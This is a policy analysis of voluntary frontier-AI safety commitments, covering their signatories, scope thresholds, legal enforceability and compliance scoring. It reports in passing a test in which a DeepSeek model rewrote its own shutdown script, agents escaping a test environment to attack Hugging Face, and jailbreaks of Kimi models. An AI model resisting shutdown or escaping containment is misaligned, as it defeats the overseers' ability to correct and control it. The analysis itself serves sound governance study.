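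The Seoul commitments have the widest geographical spread. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit, and the Carnegie Endowment hoped that more would follow at Paris and lay the groundwork for an industry-based international consensus. MLex (2025) reported that two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined days before the Paris meeting, along with Nvidia and Magic, an American coding company. That made twenty signatories, eleven of them American and three Chinese. DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose signatures would have mattered most, did not join.

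In April 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 28 full signatories to the EU code. By September it listed 21, with eight names gone and one added. None of the eight was a leading developer, so losing them hardly affects the code's coverage of dangerous capabilities. The number of signatories overstates how much the code covers, because most of the remaining 21 have no duties under the safety chapter either. That chapter applies only to the few providers whose models carry what the AI Act calls systemic risk.

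Meta's refusal was the most prominent. *AI Act*, a guide by the law firm UGGC Avocats, dates it to 18 July 2025 and notes that companies outside the code must prove compliance with the Act in other ways, under what the Commission says will be stricter controls. Meta had called the code too restrictive, according to TechInformed, while xAI complained of "overreach" and signed only the safety chapter. The chapters xAI declined concern transparency and copyright, so the code's provisions on dual-use capabilities still apply to it in full. Meta's position is less clear, but its objection may have had little to do with biological weapons or hacking, since it joined the Seoul commitments and the 2026 Accord. In July 2026 it also joined the EU's separate code on labelling AI-generated content, as Bug.hr's *I Meta prihvaća nova europska pravila za označavanje AI generiranih slika* reported.

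Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and executives from AMD and Palantir attended the White House meeting but did not sign the Accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. CNA, which lists xAI under its owner, SpaceX, reported that the six companies that signed were still the only members when officials met them on 3 December. Microsoft and Amazon did send executives to the launch of the Dumfries principles a day later, The National reported. The Accord is more specific about dangers than most press accounts suggested. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development* gives a nearly complete summary, in which the controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.

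China's list of seventeen companies, including two state-owned telecoms companies, looks impressive next to those of other codes, but the terms are weaker than AI Frontiers' comparison with Seoul implies. In the English version in AGORA's database of AI governance documents, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), companies promise to set up safety teams, test models before release, protect data and infrastructure, and disclose their governance measures. They don't make the most important promise in the Seoul text, which is to stop developing a model if its risks prove uncontrollable.

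### Five developers worth checking

The French developer Mistral has signed both the Seoul commitments and the whole EU Code. It publishes the weights of many of its models, so its participation shows that an open-weight business can accept demanding terms, at least formally.

Alibaba and DeepSeek signed the Chinese commitments but neither of the other two codes. AGORA's translation lists DeepSeek as "DeepQuest". AI Frontiers noted that DeepSeek was absent from a second round of Chinese commitments in 2025, but that round may have been a work plan that nobody had yet signed, in which case the absence means little.

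Moonshot and Xiaomi, neither of them a marginal developer, appear on none of the three lists, although the Chinese one records only the first companies to sign. NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month* described Xiaomi and DeepSeek as leading sixteen Chinese model releases in one month of autumn 2026. Moonshot was by then reviewing its Kimi models after researchers got them to explain how to carry out assassinations and produce biological weapons, according to Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks*.

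On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a release policy that requires separate approvals for hosted access and downloadable weights, so it may offer a model on its website but never release the weights. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) describes three levels of scrutiny and four areas of risk: cyber attacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. DeepSeek will test models it is considering for download with its service's protections switched off, because anyone who downloads the weights can run them that way.

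In a test the previous week, the safety organisation Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of runs with filters active and in 40% without them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Testing only the hosted version would have missed the higher rate.

When a model reaches the frontier in one of the four areas, DeepSeek may withhold the weights unless its analysis ends with what a Bulgarian news report, *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, calls an "internally documented" safety margin. Outsiders can't check a margin that the company documents only internally. DeepSeek hasn't withheld a model under the policy yet, and it can rewrite the policy at any time. Even so, the policy directly covers publishing weights, which the international codes barely address.

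### Which models count

Once a developer has joined, the code's scope clause determines which of its models fall under the promises.

| Code or policy | Models in scope | What moves the line |
|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | Generative models more powerful overall than the industry frontier | The best model, on the usual reading |
| Seoul, 2024 | General-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced | The best model |
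| China, 2024 | AI models in general, with extra attention to large ones | Nothing |
| EU Code, safety chapter | Models with systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | A decision by the Commission |
| US review framework, August 2026 | Reportedly closed, state-of-the-art models that pose a national security risk | Unknown, since the text is unpublished |
| DeepSeek, December 2026 | All candidates, with the strictest scrutiny for those at the frontier in a risk area | The best open and closed models |

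The July 2023 clause can be read in two ways. If "the current industry frontier" means the frontier at each new release, the promises about particular models apply only to models more powerful than any before them. If it means the frontier of July 2023, they apply to nearly every serious model released since. A company could defend either reading, but the first is much less demanding.

The UK government's Seoul text slightly lowered the threshold. It covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so a model that only equals its best rival is covered. But the text doesn't set a date for the comparison or specify how to measure capability. Different models can lead on different tests, so a signatory whose model trails on some of them could argue that it doesn't match the most advanced models.

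There is a deeper problem with any line that follows the best model. Let c be a model's capability, F(t) the capability of the best model at time t, and D the level at which some ability becomes dangerous. The Seoul promises apply when

c ≥ F(t),

but the danger begins when c ≥ D. While the frontier is still below D, the definition does no harm, because no dangerous model exists. After the frontier passes D, every model with

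D ≤ c < F(t)

is dangerous and out of scope, and this gap widens as the frontier advances.

Suppose that the dangerous level is 50 on some scale and the best models gain two points a month. A year after the frontier passes 50, it is at 74, and a new model that scores 70 is well past the dangerous level but outside the definition because it is below the frontier. A developer that always runs five months behind would always be ten points below the frontier. It could sign the Seoul commitments today and keep publishing the weights of dangerous models without ever releasing one that the commitments cover.

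A model that was in scope at release may later lose coverage. The Seoul text leaves open whether its developer must still monitor and protect it once newer models overtake it. Attackers don't need the newest model. NDTV Profit cites a Forbes report of a hacker who attacked as many as 100 organisations using AI agents, including DeepSeek and Kimi models and an older version of Claude.

The best argument for a moving line is the same as for a moving uplift baseline, and it works only if the stronger model is available in the same way as the weaker one. If filters and account checks restrict the stronger model while the weaker one is free to download, the weaker one may be much more useful to an attacker. DeepSeek compares each candidate with both the strongest downloadable model and the leading closed ones. The comparison with the downloadable model is the right one for estimating what a download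 adds. DeepSeek makes these comparisons separately for each risk area, so a model with mediocre overall scores but unusual hacking skill can still reach the top level.

The EU's threshold is fixed, so a model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations stays above it however far rival models advance. But as training methods improve, developers can reach the same ability with less computation, and newer models with that ability can fall below the threshold. The Commission can still designate these models, but only if it notices them.

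Under the voluntary US review framework of August 2026, which is separate from the Accord, developers can give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported that the framework apparently excludes open-weight models, and that a person familiar with the briefing said officials had defined neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk". Some developers of open models welcome the lighter burden, while others fear that customers will prefer models with the government's apparent approval. For security, open-weight models need review before release more than hosted models do, because officials can require changes to a hosted model after release but can't recall downloaded copies of an open one.

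### Developers who fall outside

Open-weight developers are the largest group outside the codes. Many of them are Chinese and are subject to state regulation even if they haven't signed a code, as Mint notes in describing the many safeguards the government imposes directly. But those rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited in The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. They don't require a developer to assess what a frontier model can do before publishing its weights. China's latest safety framework warns of models that deceive evaluators and bypass controls, but it creates no mandatory duties tied to capability.

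Firms that fine-tune other companies' models form a second group. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a small set of examples. A firm could download a general model, train it on working exploits, and sell the result as a security product. The Seoul definition excludes such a firm, both because it hasn't built a frontier model and because its version probably trails the leading models overall. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a firm that modifies a model as a new provider if the modification uses more than about a third of the computation that went into the original. For a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, that would be 10²⁵ operations. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of this, so the rule misses the modification that matters most for misuse.

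In March 2024, academic protein-design researchers, who build biological design tools, published their own set of values and commitments, which well over a hundred scientists signed as individuals. They promised to assess the risks of their AI systems, report concerning research, and buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. The last promise is the most concrete. A designed protein or virus has no effect until someone makes it, and DNA suppliers are one of the few points where an outsider can intervene. But the promise covers only the signatories' own purchases, so anyone else who downloads their software can order from a supplier that doesn't screen.

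The commitments set no capability threshold for withholding a tool, and few tools have built-in safeguards. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, found in early 2025 that about 3% of the more than 360 biological models in its database had safeguards, though many of the models are probably harmless and need none. Developers of risky tools also have limited options for safeguarding them. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its training data, but a determined user with the right data can add some back.

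Voluntary codes could extend their scope to models trained mainly on biological sequences. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for these models, a thousandth of its threshold for general models. Computation is a crude measure of biological danger, and the voluntary codes haven't adopted a similar threshold. Even if the EU Code did, it wouldn't cover many university tools, because the AI Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research.

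Military and state developers make up the last group. No defence ministry or intelligence agency has joined any of these codes, and the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. State-owned developers can still join. China Telecom's AI company and China Mobile signed the Chinese commitments, and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre funded by the Abu Dhabi government, signed at Seoul.

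It is less clear which commitments apply when a signatory builds a model for its own government. The Seoul text has no military exception, so a frontier model for a defence customer should fall under the company's thresholds, although the company can keep the details from the public. The 2023 White House testing promise covers major public releases, which excludes classified models. Nolan reports that under the 2026 review framework, the director of the National Security Agency, which both defends American networks and spies on foreign ones, decides which models are covered.

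### How much time restraint can buy

If open-weight developers outside the codes eventually match every dangerous ability, restraint by signatories only delays access to those abilities. The length of the delay depends mostly on how far behind the open models are.

In 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best models overall. The same year, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

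Suppose that a signatory finishes a model with a new hacking ability and offers that ability only to vetted security firms. An attacker it turns away can wait until a downloadable model has the same ability. If the lag is L months, restraint delays the attacker by L months, or roughly four to seven. This figure is based on five assumptions:

- Open models trail on the dangerous ability by as much as they do on the measured tasks.
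- All the companies at the frontier restrict the ability, so the attacker can't simply switch to another one.
- The restrictions stop everyone they are meant to stop.
- Open-weight developers neither hold back nor depend on the signatories' models.
- The attacker can run the open model as soon as it appears.

The third assumption is too generous. If filters and account checks stop only 80% of would-be attackers and the rest get through immediately, the average delay is 0.8 × L, or between 3.2 and 5.6 months. The fifth assumption makes the estimate too low, because the largest open models need expensive hardware and some skill to run, though an attacker can rent the hardware and hire the skill.

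The fourth assumption could matter more than either. NDTV Profit reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on its answers. If open developers rely on signatories' models in this way, withholding a model slows them down too. If a signatory keeps a model entirely private for six months, and this delays open developers by half that time, an attacker waits L + 3 months from the planned release date, or seven to ten months. The one-half is a guess, and nobody outside these companies can estimate it well.

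Open-weight developers might also withhold models, as DeepSeek now says it may. But an attacker needs only one downloadable model, so the delay depends on the fastest developer that still publishes. If three open developers trail by four, five and seven months, and the first withholds its model, the delay grows from four months to five. If the second also withholds, it grows to seven. Sixteen Chinese releases in a month suggest that the gaps between developers are small, so DeepSeek's policy on its own might add only weeks.

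Several developers acting together would achieve much more, and there are signs that some are doing so. According to the Bulgarian report, Alibaba and Tencent have also released advanced models with reduced offensive cyber abilities. A determined user may still be able to undo that reduction by fine-tuning the models.

A delay of four to seven months helps cybersecurity if software owners use it to fix their software. It helps less in biology, where vaccines, disease surveillance and DNA screening all take longer to improve. The delay applies separately to each new capability, so defenders fall behind if they are still working on the previous one.

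### Many members or demanding terms

American and Indian developers both joined the New Delhi commitments, but adding fifty more members would do nothing about dangerous capabilities. The Seoul promise to stop is far more demanding. If only the leading companies keep it, though, it will probably delay public access to those capabilities by less than a year.

A demanding code for six companies may still be the better choice, even if dozens of others ignore it, provided the six are the leading developers. Their models are the first to have each dangerous capability, when software makers and health authorities are least prepared, and everyone else can learn from their tests what is coming. The leading developers also have the staff to work out methods for testing and safeguarding models, which smaller developers can copy. By this reasoning, the Accord's omission of Microsoft and Amazon is a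 larger weakness than its omission of small European firms.

Membership among open-weight developers matters for a different reason, because they determine when the delay ends. But signing alone seems to change little. SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released since 2021 and found published safety results for only 31. For nine of those 31, the results were available by launch. Seven of the nine developers had signed the Chinese commitments, counting ByteDance through its cloud business. These figures are an imperfect measure of the code's effect, since many of the releases came before it, the companies may have tested in private, and they never promised to publish a result for every model. But if companies can meet the code's terms in private, outsiders have little reason to care who joined.

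Three modest, specific requirements for anyone who publishes model weights would probably do more than another broad pledge. Before publication, the developer would test the model without its filters, compare it with the strongest model people can already download, and show the result to an outsider. DeepSeek's policy already contains the first two steps. The Chinese commitments, which Alibaba and Tencent have signed, call for "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives", a phrase loose enough to include all three. Moonshot and Xiaomi would also have to agree, or an attacker would download one of their models instead.

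## How non-binding promises gain legal force

A company that makes a non-binding promise owes no duty to any regulator, faces no penalty for breaking it, and may rewrite or withdraw it at any time. Usually no one can sue for breach of contract either, because a contract requires an exchange and an intention to create legal obligations. A government that brokers a summit pledge generally gives only publicity in return.

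The general law still applies to a company that makes a non-binding promise. Laws against deceiving customers cover false claims about biosecurity tests, and a legislature can later turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty. The legal weight of a promise therefore depends mostly on other laws, and much less on the code that contains it.

### The White House Accord

The Accord of 29 September 2026 has very little legal backing. Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, which reproduces most of the text. Each of the six companies promises four layers of controls and audits. The table shows these promises alongside the dates the companies and officials announced on 3 December, according to CNA.

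| Layer | What the company promises | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment, and ensure that they don't hack into other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that problems get fixed | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
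| External auditor or evaluator | Obtain an independent assessment of whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the controls, receive the teams' and auditors' reports, and ensure that problems get fixed | "Aim" to review compliance by 31 January 2027 |

The dates improve on the original text because a journalist can ask on 1 January whether Meta has hired an auditor. But the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so they may start work without agreed standards to audit against. They also assess only whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends, so weak controls would pass if they worked as designed.

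The Accord carries no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, as PYMNTS pointed out. Each company can choose its own auditor. The signatories promise to meet regularly to establish standards, which could in time make the audits comparable. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a note to clients from the law firm Crowell & Moring, warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns and reports that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Lawyers may therefore worry most about an agreement on when every company should hold a model back, which would be the most useful kind.

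Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The comparison overstates the Accord's legal force, since no court can enforce it as it would a constitution.

### Government review before release

The voluntary review framework of August 2026 came out of Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and a threshold for "covered frontier models". After a government review of up to 30 days, the developer can release such a model first to "trusted partners", chosen jointly with the government, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Because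 the test covers only cyber abilities, the order would not cover a model that was highly capable in biology but mediocre at hacking.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in the arrangement authorises mandatory licensing or clearance before release, and section 5(c) states that the order creates no right enforceable in court. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) adds that an earlier draft had a 90-day access period, and that mandatory clearance would probably need an act of Congress, except for developers that do business with the federal government. That exception is large, because voluntary review could become a condition of sale for developers that want federal contracts.

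A White House official told Semafor that officials finished the detailed framework by the 1 August deadline. The companies at the August briefing agreed to it, but the administration does not plan to publish it. Nolan reported that models under review would stay in high-security environments and that even the developer's own employees would have limited access. Few voluntary codes restrict internal use, so this could be a strong safeguard. Critics objected from opposite directions. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, argued that a rulebook only the companies can read doesn't work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, saw the arrangement as "de facto licensing" conducted in private.

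Secrecy also makes it harder for a promise to gain legal force, because most of the ways this can happen start with a public statement that someone can compare with what the company did.

### Deception law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, can act against a company whose statements or omissions are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. The FTC built much of American privacy enforcement on this rule. No general federal law made most websites adopt a privacy policy, but a website that published one and then ignored it was deceiving its users. The FTC could apply the same rule to an AI developer that publishes a safety framework and then ignores it.

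Whether a voluntary promise gains legal force depends heavily on its wording. "We test every model for hacking ability before release" is a factual claim that can be false, while "we will aim to review our compliance" is very hard to disprove. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a shareholder suit against Hewlett-Packard over its chief executive's violations of the company's published ethics code, partly because the court considered such codes inherently aspirational. That case concerned securities law, but a judge could easily take the same view of a summit pledge.

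The audience for a promise also matters, because most customers never read a safety framework. But in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's Supreme Court allowed a false-advertising case to proceed over Nike's statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories, even though Nike had made many of them in press releases and letters. The parties settled before trial. An AI company therefore can't assume that its statements to journalists or officials are legally safe.

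California is now testing this route. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July incident in which the company's models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance statute. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. The state alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

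Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. No court has ruled on the allegations. The state could also win on public nuisance, which concerns whether OpenAI created a danger and doesn't require a broken promise, so a victory might not settle the legal status of safety promises.

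California is also seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. The total depends on what a court counts as a violation. Penalties would total $12,500 for five misleading statements, but $2.5 billion if the court counted a million misled customers. A court order to monitor models and secure test environments might matter more than the money, because it would legally require safeguards that OpenAI had previously offered voluntarily.

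Before the suit, Bonta had opened a formal investigation, and at the end of September his office served a subpoena on OpenAI while monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law, according to *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). California had financial reasons for restraint. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that AI investment, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, had helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

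Federal action is harder to predict. Crowell & Moring lists the FTC among the bodies investigating alleged harms from AI more aggressively. But the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the task force whose members met the Accord's signatories in December. He may know better than anyone whether the companies are keeping their promises, but still be reluctant to sue over an agreement the president has praised. The FTC's powers are also limited. A first deception case usually ends in an order about future conduct, with fines only if the company breaks it.

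Deception law also gives companies a reason not to make promises that might prove hard to keep, because a company that hasn't promised to run tests can't deceive anyone by skipping them.

### Laws that enforce a company's own framework

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Catastrophic risks are roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. A company can be fined up to $1 million per violation for breaking its framework or for making a materially false statement about its compliance, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith.

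SB 53 gives legal force to the kind of document that companies promised at Seoul. It specifies the subjects a framework must address, such as thresholds, safeguards and the risks of internal use, but not how strict the framework must be. A company could comply even with an unreasonably high threshold for biological weapons. It can also lower its standards later, as long as it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under the law.

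New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's law after amendments. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and its penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring safety audits, the feature Crowell & Moring single out. Audits address a weakness in California's approach, which relies heavily on companies' own reports and on whistleblowers.

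The caption of California's complaint against OpenAI doesn't mention SB 53, even though SB 53's maximum penalty per violation is 400 times that of the Unfair Competition Law. SB 53 may still play a part, because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state sue over violations of other statutes. But an intrusion into one company's servers falls far short of SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and general consumer law has no such threshold. The older law may therefore be more useful for incidents that are serious but not catastrophic.

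Congress could also override the state laws. According to EY, a draft House bill would block state laws on model development for three years and require outside audits, transparency reports and incident reports from frontier developers. The Justice Department has joined xAI's court challenge to a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

### The EU Code and the AI Act

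In Europe, the binding duties came before the voluntary code. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Providers that sign the Code of Practice may rely on it to show that they meet these duties until the EU publishes harmonised technical standards.

Signing the code gives a company less legal protection than following a harmonised standard. Under EU law, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply, and the regulator has to rebut that presumption. The code creates no such presumption. A signatory that keeps every promise has good evidence of compliance, but the Commission can still find a breach of the Act. A broken promise under the code isn't automatically a breach of the Act either, but the company loses its best evidence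 and has to show that it met its duty some other way.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's availability or order the provider to withdraw it. When it sets a fine, it must take into account any commitments the company made in the EU's code of practice. These powers also cover companies that didn't sign the code, so Meta's refusal to sign gave it less freedom than the publicity suggested.

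### Negligence

Someone harmed by a model can also sue its developer for negligence, even without a law on AI. The claimant has to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, wasn't careful enough, and caused the harm as a result. Codes are mostly relevant to how much care is enough. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned after the June order that voluntary frameworks with broad participation tend to become "de facto standards of care".

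Courts treat industry practice as relevant but not conclusive evidence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a tugboat owner's tugs had no working radios, missed the weather warnings, and lost barges in a storm. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the judge, Learned Hand, held the owner liable because a whole industry can be careless. An AI developer therefore can't rely on having done what every other signatory did, and one that did much less is in a worse position. Nearly all the published frameworks cover biological weapons, for example, so a company that had never tested its models for that risk would struggle to explain why.

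A company's own framework is less straightforward as evidence. Courts often let a jury hear that a company broke its own safety rules, but many refuse to treat those rules as the legal minimum, because that would punish companies for setting stricter rules than the law requires.

Causation may be the hardest part to prove. Suppose that a test the company skipped had a 70% chance of revealing a dangerous ability, and that the company, once warned, had an 80% chance of preventing the harm. The test would then have prevented it with probability

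0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56,

just above the "more likely than not" standard that civil courts generally apply. If the test had only a 60% chance of revealing the ability, the result would be 48% and the claim would probably fail. Nobody can estimate these numbers so precisely, and the uncertainty usually hurts the claimant, who has to prove the case. Many cases would also involve a criminal who chose to misuse the model, and courts can be reluctant to make one party pay for another's crime.

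Negligence law also applies only after someone has been hurt, and a company can't pay for the damage caused by a pandemic. This makes it a poor match for the rare and enormous harms that most concern the codes' drafters.

### A skipped test

A hypothetical developer with $20 billion in annual revenue has promised in its published framework to test its models' hacking ability for two weeks before every major release. Managers skip the test because a rival is about to launch, but the company's launch document states that it followed the framework.

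Under the Accord, the internal team should notice a skipped test, the auditor might notice it, and the board committee should make sure that someone fixes the problem. All three report within the company. Skipping the test may not breach the Accord, which calls for monitoring of cyber risks but does not specify a test. If the committee first hears about the omission a month after launch, the company will probably run the test late, and it does not have to tell anyone outside.

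Under SB 53, if the test concerned catastrophic risk as the law defines it, the company committed two violations by breaking its framework and then making a false statement about it. The maximum penalty would be $2 million. The attorney general would first have to learn of the violations, but the company must summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model, and a careful reader might notice the omission. The law also protects employees who report certain dangers and violations.

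If the company has signed the EU Code's safety chapter, it must report the model's risks and evaluations to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, before putting the model on the market. Officials could see that the test was missing, but the company could argue that it had assessed the hacking risk adequately in another way. If that argument failed, the Commission could fine the company up to 3% of turnover, or $600 million, and restrict the model.

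To compare the incentives, let G be what the company gains by skipping the test, F the fine, and p the chance of having to pay it. On money alone, skipping pays when

G > pF.

If the new model brings in $10 million a day, launching two weeks early is worth $140 million. A $2 million fine under California's SB 53 wouldn't deter an early launch even if the company were certain to pay it, and it equals less than an hour of the company's revenue. The EU's maximum fine would deter an early launch if the chance of paying it were above about 23%, and a smaller fine would need a higher chance. SB 53 probably has more effect through embarrassment and the evidence it gives journalists and litigants than through fines.

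The company could instead delete the test from its framework the day before launch. Nothing in the Accord prevents this. Under SB 53, the company would no longer be breaking its framework, and it would have 30 days to publish the change and its reasons, so the model could be on sale for weeks before the change became public. In the EU, deleting the test would achieve much less because the duty to evaluate the model comes from the Act, not the company's framework. A simple amendment to SB 53 would close most of the gap by letting a weaker framework apply only to models released at least 30 days after the company publishes it.

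### Should the promises stay voluntary?

Speed is the most obvious argument for voluntary codes. The Accord's first deadlines fell about three months after the signing, while EY thought it unlikely in June that Congress would pass sweeping AI regulation in 2026. The companies also have most of the relevant expertise, and good tests change too quickly for a statute to describe them. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) argues on economic grounds that government should partner with innovators instead of burdening them with unnecessary rules. According to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026), the vice president made a similar case at the Accord's launch for working with companies.

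The best argument against giving promises legal force is that it can make them worse, because a company that risks a penalty for breaking its framework has good reason to write a vague one. Early frameworks were experiments, and some of their thresholds and tests were bound to be mistaken. If every mistake had carried a fine, companies would probably have promised less, and outsiders would have learned less about how they think. SB 53 has this problem because it enforces whatever the company writes. The AI Act has less of this problem because vague drafting doesn't reduce a company's underlying duty, but regulators then have to know what good testing looks like.

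The opposing argument is that a voluntary code gives politicians a reason not to legislate. According to Basu, the Accord formalised self-regulation as Washington's response to a run of alarming safety failures. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety. Meanwhile, some potential victims of AI-driven attacks face binding demands. PYMNTS reported that the European Central Bank gave the largest eurozone banks until 31 October to show how they would defend against such attacks.

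It is hard to know how much the codes have delayed legislation. In October 2026, three years after the first White House commitments, Congress was still considering the FRONTIER Act, which shares many of the Accord's principles. But Congress is slow on most subjects and might have passed nothing even without the codes. In the states, voluntary promises seem to have made legislation easier. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are built around safety frameworks, which the leading companies had been writing for about two years when California's legislature passed SB 53.

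Voluntary codes are most likely to delay legislation when officials can present them as a complete solution. A fixed date for reviewing whether to legislate would make that harder, but the 2026 Accord doesn't include one.

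## What scoring of published documents shows

The Seoul signatories promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025, and this is the easiest promise to check. According to a December 2025 copy of METR's index of these documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve of the twenty signatories had published one: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Six had published nothing of the kind: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its own devices.

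Nine of the eleven American signatories published a framework. Three of the nine others did, and the three Chinese companies were among the six that did not. Two of the twelve companies that published, Nvidia and xAI, were late. In March 2025 xAI had published only a draft, and METR still listed Nvidia as having no framework, though it included Nvidia in its comparison later that month.

The count then seems to have stopped at twelve. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) lists the same six companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June, still lists Zhipu (now Z.ai) as having no framework, and its reviewers urged Mistral to publish one. Mistral's lack of a published framework matters most for dual-use capabilities because it releases open-weight models. As a signatory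 of the EU Code, Mistral has to give the AI Office a framework, so officials may have read an unpublished one.

The Seoul deadline probably led companies to write frameworks. METR had three to compare in August 2024 and twelve by March 2025. But a simple count gives Cohere's framework, which is mostly about malware and discrimination, the same weight as Anthropic's, and it doesn't show whether anyone inside a company follows the document. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) rated some frameworks "substantially implemented", but based this on the companies' own survey answers. The institute couldn't tell whether others had been implemented.

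### The White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen companies that joined the 2023 commitments, including Apple, which signed in July 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the original wording. A company earned a point if its own published documents showed, by the end of 2024, that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis didn't count.

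Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 pairs, or about 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest. Companies earned points on roughly half the pairs, so two people guessing at that rate would agree about half the time, and 76% is only about midway between guessing and perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments, which is a plausible explanation for indicators such as "protect children".

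The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores. The early signatories were mostly the large developers, which already had safety teams and published a lot, so these scores don't show that joining early, or joining the forum, improved a company's behaviour.

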